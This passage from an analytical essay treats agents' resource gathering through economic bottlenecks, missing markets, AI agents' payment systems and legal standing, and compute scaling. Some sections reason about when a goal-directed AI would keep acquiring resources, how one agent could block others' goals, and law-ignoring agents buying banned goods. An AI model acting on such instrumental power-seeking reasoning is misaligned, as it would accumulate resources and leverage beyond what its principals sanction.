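Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the same reasoning to the whole American economy. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and combine the tasks with an elasticity of 0.3. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes. Output is then multiplied by

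(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table's ceiling of 2 applies when *s* and σ are both one half. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 1%. If machines became infinitely productive at cognitive work worth a third of GDP, output would rise by less than a fifth. Even if that work were worth 95% of GDP, output would be only 3.6 times as large.

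These results depend heavily on the elasticity. At 0.75, the same change in cognitive work would more than triple output. Jones and Tonetti support their lower figure by citing a large literature on how well capital replaces labour, nearly all of which finds elasticities below 1. They also point out that computers' share of income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, buyers would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

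How much income grows over time depends on how fast machines take over the remaining tasks. In a simulation where machines keep improving at the pace of private business as a whole, average income in 2060 is only 13% above its old trend. If they improve everywhere at the pace of the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

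The historical data behind the slower simulation are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic". Their data imply that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had happened half as fast as ChatGPT reported, this minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

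Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that automation will come sooner than any of their scenarios allow, and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040. The disagreement is mostly about how long the bottlenecks will last. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) likewise attributes much of the gap between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links.

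Both sides can accept that an agent gains more by taking on new tasks than by getting better at those it already does. Benjamin Jones calculates the effect for research, assuming an elasticity of 0.5 and that people account for two thirds of the cost. If machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks they do now, the rate of progress would be multiplied by 2.25. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, with the same infinite productivity, it would be multiplied by 4, and if they took over 90%, by 225.

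Destructive goals are an exception, because a chain is easier to break than to strengthen. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) warns that weak links may slow the benefits of AI while speeding up the risks, since damage to one link can do great harm. Building a road requires every permit, so an agent that wants to stop it may need to block only one.

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers what happens when machines can do every task. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can grow without limit only if the amount of that work grows too or its value rises without limit. Work is *supplementary* if output can keep growing without either. He assumes that some finite amount of compute can replace any human work, and that compute keeps growing. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy machines need. Under these assumptions, the economy automates all bottleneck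 work, and in the long run output grows at the same rate as compute.

The two-input example shows why. If the elasticity stays at 0.5 but the agent can turn four units of *x* into one unit of *y*, its best output is 2/9 × (*x* + 4) once *x* is above 2. With 100 units of *x* it produces about 23 instead of 1.98, and every further unit adds 2/9. Output no longer has a ceiling, even though the two inputs are no better at replacing each other in production than before.

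Restrepo's argument is sound given its premises, but it concerns the total value of what an economy produces, and a particular final goal may have different bottlenecks. He suggests arts and crafts as an example of supplementary work, but for an agent that wants the people of one valley to go on weaving carpets by hand, the weavers are the bottleneck, and no amount of growth elsewhere will replace them.

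### Is research getting harder?

Progress can also require more research effort over time, if people make the easier discoveries first. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested this by dividing the growth rate of some useful quantity, such as crop yields, by the research effort behind it. They measured effort as the number of researchers that research spending could hire at the wages of highly educated workers.

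The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but the research effort needed to sustain that pace rose 18-fold. Research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18, or by a factor of 8 on the most conservative measure of research spending. In the American economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms studied.

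There were exceptions. On one measure, research on cotton yields became more productive. Cancer research also became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s, then less so. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people. By 2006, the figure was just over one.

Whether this counts as a falling conversion rate depends on the goal. Bloom and colleagues measure progress in percentages, so going from a thousand transistors to two thousand counts the same as going from a billion to two billion. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the count by about three million. An agent that only wanted as many transistors on a chip as possible would have got over 100,000 times more from each researcher in 2014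 than in 1971.

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute the explanation that ideas have become harder to find. They linked patents to records of all private American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. They too find that research spending rose much faster than growth, but in their data patents per dollar of research also rose, and the link between a firm's patents and its growth did not weaken. Growth slowed for other reasons, which the study does not identify. Patents cover only some ideas, and the estimates are not causal, but the findings cast doubt on the claim that slow growth means ideas are scarce.

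The same data still show strong diminishing returns at any one time. Fort and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of patents to research spending within a firm (the percentage rise in patents that goes with a 1% rise in spending) rose from 0.26 to 0.48. On the later figure, a firm that doubles its research spending gets about 39% more patents, compared with about 20% on the earlier one. Bloom and colleagues also accept that doubling research within a single year could lead to duplicated work and less talented recruits, and that a gradual increase might largely avoid both. An agent that saves for decades and then spends everything at once would run into this problem.

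### When to stop

Even without diminishing returns, an agent with a deadline should stop gathering at some point. Suppose its means start at 1 and grow at rate *g* for as long as it reinvests them. At time *s* it stops gathering and puts its whole stock to work until the deadline *T*. The stock does not wear out, and each unit of it produces one unit of progress a year. Total progress is

e^(*gs*) × (*T* − *s*).

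Gathering for longer gives the agent a larger stock but less time to use it. The gain and the loss balance when the time left equals 1/*g*, so the best time to stop is *s* = *T* − 1/*g*. If the deadline is closer than 1/*g*, the agent should not gather at all.

At 10% growth, 1/*g* is ten years. An agent with a 30-year goal should gather for 20 years and work for the last ten, which yields about 74 units of progress instead of the 30 it would get by starting at once. An agent with a five-year goal should start at once. Neither agent would do better by splitting its stock between gathering and working. Gallow's milk-delivery agent, which wants to finish as soon as possible, is an extreme case of a short deadline.

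In this model, the best stopping time does not depend on how rich the agent is, but with a bottleneck it does. Suppose the yearly rate of progress follows the production function with an elasticity of 0.5, with *y* still at 1 and *x* growing from 1 at 10% a year. With a 30-year deadline, the best plan is to gather for about four and a half years, which yields 31 units of progress instead of the 30 from not gathering at all. An agent that followed the earlier rule and gathered for 20 years would get fewer than 18. An agent that started with twice as much *x* as *y* would have no reason to gather any more *x*.

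Some agents have no fixed deadline but face a constant risk, *h* per year, that an accident or a rival will stop them permanently. If an agent's resources grow at rate *g* and it gathers them for *s* years before starting work, its expected progress without diminishing returns is e^((*g* − *h*)*s*)/*h*. If *g* is less than *h*, the agent should start work immediately. If *g* is greater than *h*, waiting longer always increases expected progress, so an agent that always chose the better date would never start. Real growth eventually slows, and the agent should stop gathering when its growth rate has fallen to *h*.

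### Goals that resources can satisfy

All these calculations assume that more progress is always better, as it is when the goal is to compute digits of pi. Gallow quotes Bostrom's claim that an agent with that goal would often have reason "to acquire an unlimited amount of physical resources". But a satiable goal, such as delivering one quart of milk or vaccinating everyone on an island, can be achieved completely, or almost completely, with a finite amount of resources.

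An agent with a satiable goal would still gather more resources to be surer of success, as Arbital's button and Bostrom's 32 paperclips illustrate. But it will accept far less risk to get them than an agent whose utility grows in proportion to its resources. If the first agent already has a 99.9% chance of success, more resources can add at most 0.1 percentage points, so it should refuse any expansion that carries more than a 0.1% chance of ruining the goal. The second would accept even a 90% chance of losing everything if success would multiply its resources by more than ten.

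The satiable agent has reason to keep gathering only while the risks of gathering are smaller than the reduction in its risk of failure. Suppose each tenfold increase in resources cuts the chance of failure by a factor of ten, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 and then to 1 in 100,000, but also carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruining the goal, perhaps by provoking opposition. The first increase is worthwhile because it removes a risk of 9 in 10,000 and adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. The second removes only 9 in 100,000 and adds the same 1 in 10,000, so the agent should stop. It would have reason to continue only if expansion became safer as it grew, which is more plausible for an agent with no rivals left than for one surrounded by them.

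Gathering resources has other drawbacks that could outweigh such small gains. Gallow mentions that more options take more deliberation, and that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. His finding that agents with random desires lean towards leaving less to chance gives the reply only limited support, because gathering is often a gamble itself.

To be useful, extra resources must also reduce the kind of failure that remains. If the milk has arrived and the agent's only doubt is whether it misunderstood the order, more trucks will not help. The agent could ask the customer, which takes almost no resources. If the customer has gone and left no record, extra resources may barely reduce the doubt, so a bottleneck limits certainty as well as output.

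Finally, the reply assumes that the agent aims to maximize its probability of success. Designers could instead give it the goal of making success at least 99.9% likely, and an agent that has reached that level gains nothing by raising the probability further. It might still keep checking its estimate of that probability, unless its goal also specifies how much checking is enough.

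## What money can buy, and what has no seller

A bottleneck does little harm to an agent that can sell some of what it has and buy what it lacks. Money makes such exchanges much easier. Suppose an economy has 1,000 kinds of goods, and each trader has one kind to offer and wants one other. Under barter, a trader must find someone who has what she wants and wants what she has, and about one stranger in a million fits. With money, she can sell to one person and buy from another. About one stranger in a thousand fits each role, so she needs about 2,000 meetings instead of about a million.

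Money also lets its holder put off choosing. Suppose the forest agent can afford either a fire engine or a team of wardens, and next summer is equally likely to bring fires or illegal loggers. If it buys now, it has an even chance of choosing the right protection, whereas if it waits until the threat appears, it can be sure of choosing correctly and can still afford full protection as long as prices don't rise. But its neighbours may need the same thing at the same time. If that doubles the price, the agent can afford only half as much, and waiting gives it no more protection on average than buying now.

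An agent that does not yet know its final goal has even more reason to hold money, as long as what it ends up wanting can be bought.

### A price for everything

In *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* (1954), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu proved that an ideal economy has a set of prices that balances supply and demand for all goods at once. Their proof assumes that every good has a market, nobody is big enough to move prices, and doubling a firm's inputs never more than doubles its output, along with some further technical conditions. Debreu later defined a good by its physical description, its place, its date and the circumstances in which the seller must deliver it. A fire engine delivered in July if the forest is burning is therefore a different good from one delivered in July if it isn't. Markets are *complete* when every such good has a price, so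 the forest agent could buy protection against each threat today at known prices.

With complete markets, a richer agent can afford everything a poorer one can and more, which is close to what Tarsney calls inclusion. Formal models that let resources flow freely to any use in effect assume something like this. But nobody in Arrow and Debreu's model needs to hold money, because everyone settles all their trades at the start, for every contingency, and has no later choices to save for. In reality, money is worth keeping because many of those markets are missing.

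Some goods have no seller because nobody can supply them. The president of the United States can give orders to a great many people but, as *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* points out, cannot order a virus to stop replicating. In other cases an owner exists but refuses to sell, often only because the offer is too low. A farmer who turns down $5,000 a hectare may accept $50,000.

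Other goods are hard to put into a contract. Parents who want a tutor to make their child curious can pay by the hour or for exam marks, but no court could decide whether the tutor had made the child curious.

A market can also collapse because buyers can't check quality, as George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Suppose used cars are worth between nothing and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and each is worth 50% more to a buyer. Every car ought to be sold, but if buyers can't tell the cars apart, they all sell at one price. At $6,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $6,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $3,000 on average to their owners and $4,500 to a buyer, so the buyer would overpay. The same happens at every price, so nobody trades. A rich buyer could still buy ten cars at a loss, drive them all for a month and keep the best, but this works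 only because driving a car reveals how good it is.

### Goods that may not be sold

Law and custom close some markets that would otherwise work. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), the political philosopher Michael Walzer lists fourteen *blocked exchanges*, including sales of human beings, votes, verdicts, exemptions from jury duty, and honours. He argues that each area of life has its own standard for who should get what, and that blocking these sales stops the rich from coming out ahead in every area. His list also includes love, friendship and divine grace, though no one has to enforce a ban on selling those.

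In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), Michael Sandel separates goods that money can buy from goods that it can't. Someone can hire a companion but not a friend, and a bought Nobel Prize would not be the honour the buyer wanted, because the payment spoils the good. A bought kidney, however, works as well as a donated one. Sandel worries that poverty may push people into selling goods like kidneys, and that putting a price on such goods may lead people to value them in the wrong way.

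No amount of money will buy a friend, but an agent that doesn't care about the law may still be able to buy a kidney where selling them is banned. The ban raises the price, adds a risk of punishment and drives away most sellers. Bans also change with time and place. In 1863 the Union let a drafted man pay $300 to stay out of the American Civil War, and Iran allows paid kidney donation today. Only an agent that treats the law as a side constraint, a limit it won't break to further its goals, has to regard a banned good as unavailable.

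In *Markets Without Limits* (2016), Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski argue that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. People may give away a kidney, so they may sell one. Brennan and Jaworski answer the worry about what a price expresses by saying that the meaning of money varies between cultures, and that a society should change a taboo that leads to deaths. They answer the worry about exploitation by saying that better rules, such as a minimum price, would usually improve on a ban. This seems persuasive about kidneys. The principle doesn't undermine the ban on buying verdicts, since a juror may not acquit a guilty friend for free either, and it has no bearing on friendship, which money couldn't buy under any law.

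### Buying a thing and funding an attempt

Lists of things money can't buy tend to be too pessimistic, because a little more money makes almost any plan easier. The economist Robin Hanson, in *What Can Money Buy Directly?*, suggests it is more useful to ask what money can buy directly. A grocery customer buys oranges directly, because the number of oranges depends almost entirely on how much the customer pays, and the customer needs to know almost nothing about oranges. Money would also help someone travel to where oranges grow wild, dig up a tree, ship it home and try to keep it alive, but only indirectly, because success would depend mostly on the person's effort and skill.

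If an agent could buy everything it wanted directly, skill at earning could substitute for every other skill. An agent that is good at earning but bad at horticulture gets as many oranges for a dollar as a botanist does. But when money can only fund an attempt to grow something, the botanist gets more for the same dollar.

Hanson thinks people could buy far more things directly than they do now by using *incentive contracts*. The buyer measures the outcome, gives someone control over whatever affects it, and pays them more the higher the measure goes. When ships carried convicts to Australia, paying for each convict who arrived alive worked much better than paying for each one who set out. Hanson would extend this to beauty. Independent observers would rate pictures and video of a client at the start and six months later, and an agent who controls the client's clothes and hair would earn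 a fee for each point of improvement. Rival agents could bid for the job.

The forest agent could use the same method without knowing any forestry, by paying a contractor each year for every hectare that satellite images show as green. But the contractor could fell the old trees and plant fast-growing pines, which would also show as green. Hanson accepts that a contractor who can corrupt the measure is a problem, but argues that the buyer still gains if the effect is modest. A commenter doubted this for happiness, Hanson's most ambitious example, because nearly every sign of happiness comes from the person being measured, who may be able to fake it. The method works best where the buyer can say what a good result is and recognise one, and in many fields both require expertise.

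### The king and the dairy farmer

In 1774, as smallpox spread through Dorset, an English dairy farmer named Benjamin Jesty took his wife and two children to a cow with cowpox, scratched their arms and rubbed in pus from the animal. Dairy workers knew that people who had caught cowpox, a mild disease, did not catch smallpox, and none of the three ever caught it. The same year, smallpox killed Louis XV of France, who had a government's wealth and some of the most respected doctors in Europe. *What Money Cannot Buy* (Wentworth, 2020) uses the contrast to argue that money cannot replace some kinds of knowledge. If the king had offered a huge reward for protection against smallpox, Jesty would have been one claimant among many faith healers and sellers of snake oil, and the king could not have picked him out.

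The argument applies only to fields where outsiders find it hard to judge performance and many people claim, perhaps sincerely, to be experts. In such a field, a buyer who is not already an expert cannot buy good work, however much she offers. Wentworth thinks this is true of software, interface design and computer security. Learning the subject first does not solve the problem, because false experts also sell lessons.

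This problem is worse than the one in Akerlof's car market because the seller may be sincere. The owner of a bad car knows it is bad, so a buyer can ask for a warranty and see who refuses. A doctor who believes in bleeding his patients will sign the warranty, so asking for one would not have shown Louis that the treatment was bad, and he could not have collected on it.

The history supports the argument less than the story suggests, because a riskier protection, deliberate infection with a small dose of smallpox itself, was already for sale. In 1768 Catherine the Great of Russia paid the English doctor Thomas Dimsdale £10,000 and a pension to inoculate her, and doctors inoculated Louis XVI within weeks of his grandfather's death. English doctors had been comparing deaths with and without inoculation since the 1720s, so Catherine could see that the method worked without understanding the disease.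 Jesty's treatment had no comparable record, since he had treated three people and published nothing.

*When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, which Wentworth wrote later in 2020, applies the argument to Jeff Bezos. Wentworth writes that there is probably some way to turn a billion dollars into a cure for cancer within five years, but that Bezos does not know it and could not tell someone who did from the thousands who wrongly think they do. The example does not distinguish between two possibilities. If somebody knows the way, Bezos has Louis's problem of recognising that person. If nobody does, there is no seller, and he can only fund attempts to find out.

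A reader's review of the essay distinguishes two claims. The weaker one, that things money and power can't obtain may become the bottleneck, follows from what a bottleneck is and is hard to dispute. The stronger one is that, past some level of wealth and power, knowledge is the most common bottleneck or the only one. Whether that is true depends on the goal. The pi agent already knows its algorithm and needs chips, while the forest agent may know exactly which plot it needs and be waiting for the owner to change his mind.

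Wentworth sets the level of wealth surprisingly low, at a yearly income in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. He thinks that with this much he could probably arrange the experiments for a cancer cure if he knew exactly which ones to run, and that the prospect of profit would secure regulatory approval. But his own argument counts against this, because investors would have to tell him from the thousands of others who claim to have a cure, and an expert they couldn't recognise would need his own money.

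### Can a buyer get round ignorance?

Wentworth concedes that outsiders can learn something from incentives. Jesty was treating his own family, and hobbyists have less reason to flatter a customer. He calls such signs "leaky filters", but several used together can be powerful. Suppose one claimant in 1,000 is a real expert, and a check passes 90% of experts and 10% of pretenders. After one check, fewer than 1% of those left are experts. After four, 87% are, although the checks also reject about a third of the real experts. Money can pay for more checks, but they have to be independent. If every doctor at court trained at the same school, a fourth opinion adds little to the first.

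*Prizes* let a buyer pay only for success, but someone may still have to judge the experts. One commenter imagined Bezos offering five billion dollars for a cancer cure, with rewards for steps along the way, and researchers borrowing at high interest to compete. The lenders would then have to judge which researchers deserved a loan. That may be easier for them than for Bezos, because there are many lenders and some of them know medicine. But to reward the steps, Bezos would need to know which results were real progress toward a cure.

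*Track records* help most when the buyer gets many tries. Suppose 1,000 advisers answer a yes-or-no question every week, and one of them is always right. Each week the buyer follows the majority, then dismisses everyone who was wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, she dismisses at least half of the remaining advisers, so she can make at most nine mistakes. With a million advisers, the limit rises only to 19. A commenter on Wentworth's essay cited a general form of this result. Another replied that it covers the easy cases, where outcomes are frequent and clear. Louis had only one try, and the problems caused by badly written software may take years to appear.

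Contests give a record more quickly. One commenter would hire a YouTuber known as LockPickingLawyer, who shows how easily many commercial locks open. Someone objected that locks may not be the building's weak point, so the buyer would be paying for the skill easiest to display. The commenter replied that he would trust the lockpicker about locks and spend the time saved on everything else. He had found a tai chi teacher in a similar way, through a tournament winner's coach, and learned just enough from that teacher to recognise a better one.

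People can check some results that they could never have produced. For example, a seller tells a colour-blind buyer that two balls are red and green, though they look identical to her. The buyer puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the seller answers correctly 20 times in a row, she has good reason to believe the balls differ, because a bluffer would have about one chance in a million of doing that.

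Results are easiest to check in mathematics, because a computer can verify a formal proof line by line. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2000, and in November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof, found with AI. A buyer who wanted only to know whether the hypothesis is true would now have what she paid for. But a computer can't certify that mathematicians have understood the proof, and the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the road from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding" as arduous. According to the update, the principles behind the prize rules concern broad acceptance as well as correctness.

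AI advisers make existing expertise much cheaper, and an AI agent that already has wide knowledge needs to buy less of it. An adviser trained on every medical text of 1774 could have told Louis about inoculation, though not about Jesty. A buyer can also test one adviser on the subjects she knows before relying on it for the rest, which she can't do with a different specialist for each subject. She still has to judge whether its accuracy carries over to the other subjects, and whose interests it serves. The philosophical paper *Living with Ignorance* examines a non-expert who knows that the expert knows more and has somewhat different interests. A customer whose adviser comes from a company with products to sell is in much the same position.

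Researchers have proposed having AI systems debate each other so that a weaker judge can find the truth by examining the points they dispute. When a commenter suggested using debate to test supposed experts, another replied that it is harder to work out which questions to ask. That seems right for a buyer who doesn't know what she needs, but Louis knew what to ask, and so does anyone looking for a cancer cure.

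Holding money may still be useful where no check works. Another reader, reviewing *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth*, suggests that an agent might learn little from research now but learn what to do from later events. If it had savings, it could then act at once. The forest agent has the same reason to wait and see whether fires or loggers come. In both cases, prices may rise if everyone learns the answer at the same time.

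### What an AI agent can do with money

An AI agent that buys something in 2026 usually spends a person's money through that person's accounts. OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, watch for price drops and look for apartments. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, they also start a refund request once the user approves. OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on December 2. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave American Plus users access to ChatGPT Wallet, the feature that lets agents pay, on the same day.

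*OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) explains how a purchase works. The user adds a card once, then reviews the items, total and card for each purchase and approves it with a check such as a fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a payment token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real card. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand over purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. Some products already give the agent more freedom. With MoonPay's PayBox, which Fortune (2026) likens to a purse that the agent carries, the user puts in money from a bank account or in cryptocurrency and tells the agent what to buy.

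An AI agent can buy less with the same money than a person can. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* describes a partnership that could in principle let OpenAI's agents pay at more than 175 million places that take Visa. But Amazon stops agents from buying on its site, United Airlines has said it will not let them book tickets, and Constantin adds that Schwab and JPMorgan block them too. Other shops block agents by accident, when fraud systems mistake a legitimate purchase for theft. These are missing markets of an unusual kind, because the same goods are for sale to people.

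American law does not treat AI systems as persons with rights and duties of their own, according to *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026), so an agent cannot own property or make a binding contract in its own name. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood by statute, which stops judges from recognising it later. The Nonhuman Rights Project is challenging Utah's law in court, according to *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, would bar AI systems from owning land, financial accounts or digital assets, and would assign whatever they earn to the people responsible for them.

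An agent's lack of legal standing matters little when it buys oranges, because the exchange is over in a minute. It matters much more for the contracts Arrow and Debreu imagined, in which a seller promises today to deliver next July if the forest burns. An agent that holds the keys to a cryptocurrency account can pay for such a promise, but it can't sue a seller who breaks it. The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that letting advanced AI systems own property and make contracts could be useful, partly because the law could then hold them to account by taking their assets. AI Frontiers warns that such rights could help an AI gather wealth and power at everyone else's expense, but acknowledges that a powerful enough system might do so without them.

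A corporation may offer another route, since it is already a legal person and the four states' laws leave open whether AI agents may run one. Ohio's bill would prevent this by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager. Elsewhere, a company run by agents might be able to buy the forest agent's plot and sue the owner if he failed to hand it over, but its shares would still need an owner who can legally hold them.

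## What compute can be turned into

For most goals, an agent has to take several steps before compute is useful. It has to buy chips and the power to run them, then use the chips to train a more capable AI model or run an existing one for longer. The results still have to bring progress on the goal. An agent that computes digits of pi can skip the model because it already has an algorithm, but few other goals allow this.

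### Buying compute

The limited supply of AI chips mainly affects large buyers. Someone can rent fifty chips the same day, and twice as many for twice the money, but nobody has a million to spare. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026), AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply.

Very large sums of money can be turned into compute, given time. The research group Epoch AI reports that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But spending more does little to increase this year's supply of chips, and mainly changes who gets them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most advanced chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies, and a new factory takes years to build.

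Electricity is another limit. If each chip draws two kilowatts, counting its share of cooling and networking, a million chips need two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors. Connecting a site of that size to the grid can take years. Spending more can shorten the wait. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI had 100,000 chips running in a former factory in Memphis about four months after starting work, partly because it brought in gas turbines instead of waiting for the grid.

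Some buyers also face a legal barrier. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. A determined buyer can sometimes get around the rules by smuggling chips or renting them in a third country, but this probably works much better for thousands of chips than for millions.

### What training buys

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Its *loss* is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as training compute grows, roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute.

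Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

loss = 1.69 + 406/*N*^0.34 + 411/*D*^0.28.

*N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations. The 1.69 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text itself is unpredictable. The paper's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion values and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table starts with Chinchilla and splits each tenfold increase in compute evenly between a larger model and more text. The last column converts the loss into the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty.

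| Training operations | Loss | Equally likely tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 6.9 |
| 6 × 10^24 | 1.86 | 6.5 |
| 6 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 6.1 |
| no limit | 1.69 | 5.4 |

The first tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by less than 4%, and the second by less than 3%. Later researchers have adjusted the constants, but the returns still diminish.

These papers are now mostly of historical interest, because nobody wants low loss, meaning low error in predicting text, for its own sake. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that measuring how well a model predicts text misses much of what makes it capable. Labs now also train models by reinforcement learning, often on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason at length before replying. Epoch AI's *AI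 capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of many benchmarks rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of these "reasoning models". In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration.

It is harder to say how much faster capability itself is growing. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, points out that such claims need a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature, and no such scale exists for AI. So whether compute has diminishing returns in capability may depend on the choice of index. An agent with a definite goal can avoid the problem by measuring its progress directly, for example in digits or hectares.

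Kaplan also reports that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and public estimates have typically been too high. That is less than 170 times what Chinchilla used. By the 2022 formula, that increase would lower Chinchilla's loss by only about 7%, which suggests that much of the improvement since then came from changes in method. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from 2025, had called compute scaling "the key to AI progress".

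Epoch AI separates the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute by comparing the trend in capabilities with the compute that went into each model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year, so a model that takes six million chip-hours to train this year would take one million next year. But researchers find better algorithms largely by running experiments, which also use chips. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

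### Answers get cheaper

An agent that needs only the abilities of today's models can pay for answers instead of training a model, and the price is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies a great deal with the task. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to four hundredths of a cent. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold a year on one set of competition problems to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

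Falling prices for model answers give an agent a reason to hold money instead of compute. At 30 cents each, a million answers cost $300,000. If the price falls 13-fold in a year, an agent that can wait that long pays about $23,000. But this saving applies only to abilities that some model already has. An agent that needs a model better than any in existence has to pay for the research and training itself, or wait for somebody else to do so.

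### Can compute replace researchers?

In some forecasts, AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software faster and faster without new chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the supply of AI research labour could grow about 25-fold a year, the product of tenfold growth in effective training compute and 2.5-fold growth in the compute for running models. How useful that labour would be depends on how easily it can replace compute for experiments. If it can't replace any (an elasticity of substitution of zero) and compute for experiments also grows 2.5-fold, 25 times as much labour produces only 2.5 times as much research.

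Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity from what four leading labs bought between 2014 and 2024. The more easily a lab can substitute compute for researchers, the more compute per researcher it will buy when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They fitted two versions of the model. Compute and researchers are strong substitutes in the first, but in the second the elasticity is close to zero, which means labs need them in nearly fixed proportions.

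The versions disagree because they count compute differently. Suppose that compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and labs respond by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Since 100 is 10², this implies an elasticity of 2. But suppose the largest training runs have also grown 100-fold, and that a useful experiment has to be as large as they are. Each researcher can then run exactly as many experiments as before. An experiment uses 100 times the compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs ten times more relative to wages, yet labs have not cut back on experiments per researcher at all. That implies an elasticity of zero. (The numbers are invented, but the two calculations follow the two versions.)

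Much therefore depends on whether small experiments can show what will work in a large model. A researcher who can get reliable results from a model a thousandth of the size has plenty of compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed and leaves open whether experiments must grow with the largest models. Kaplan's figures may slightly favour the more optimistic version. If outsiders also overestimated training runs before 2025, experiments on that scale have not become as expensive as the second version assumes. But Whitfill and Wu had little data on research compute or wages, and neither estimate seems solid enough to settle this.

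AIs that do research also need chips to run on. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models only this use of compute. It leaves out training and experiments, and doesn't address how a lab should divide its chips among the three. A lab with a fixed number of chips has to make that choice, because each chip used to run another AI researcher is one fewer for testing that researcher's ideas.

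### Why cheap checking matters

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in one attempt out of 1,000. If a quick test can tell right answers from wrong ones, an agent can run the model 5,000 times and have a better than 99% chance of finding a right answer. Without a test, it has about five right answers among 4,995 wrong ones, and choosing at random is no better than making one attempt. Taking the most common answer helps only if the wrong answers differ enough from one another.

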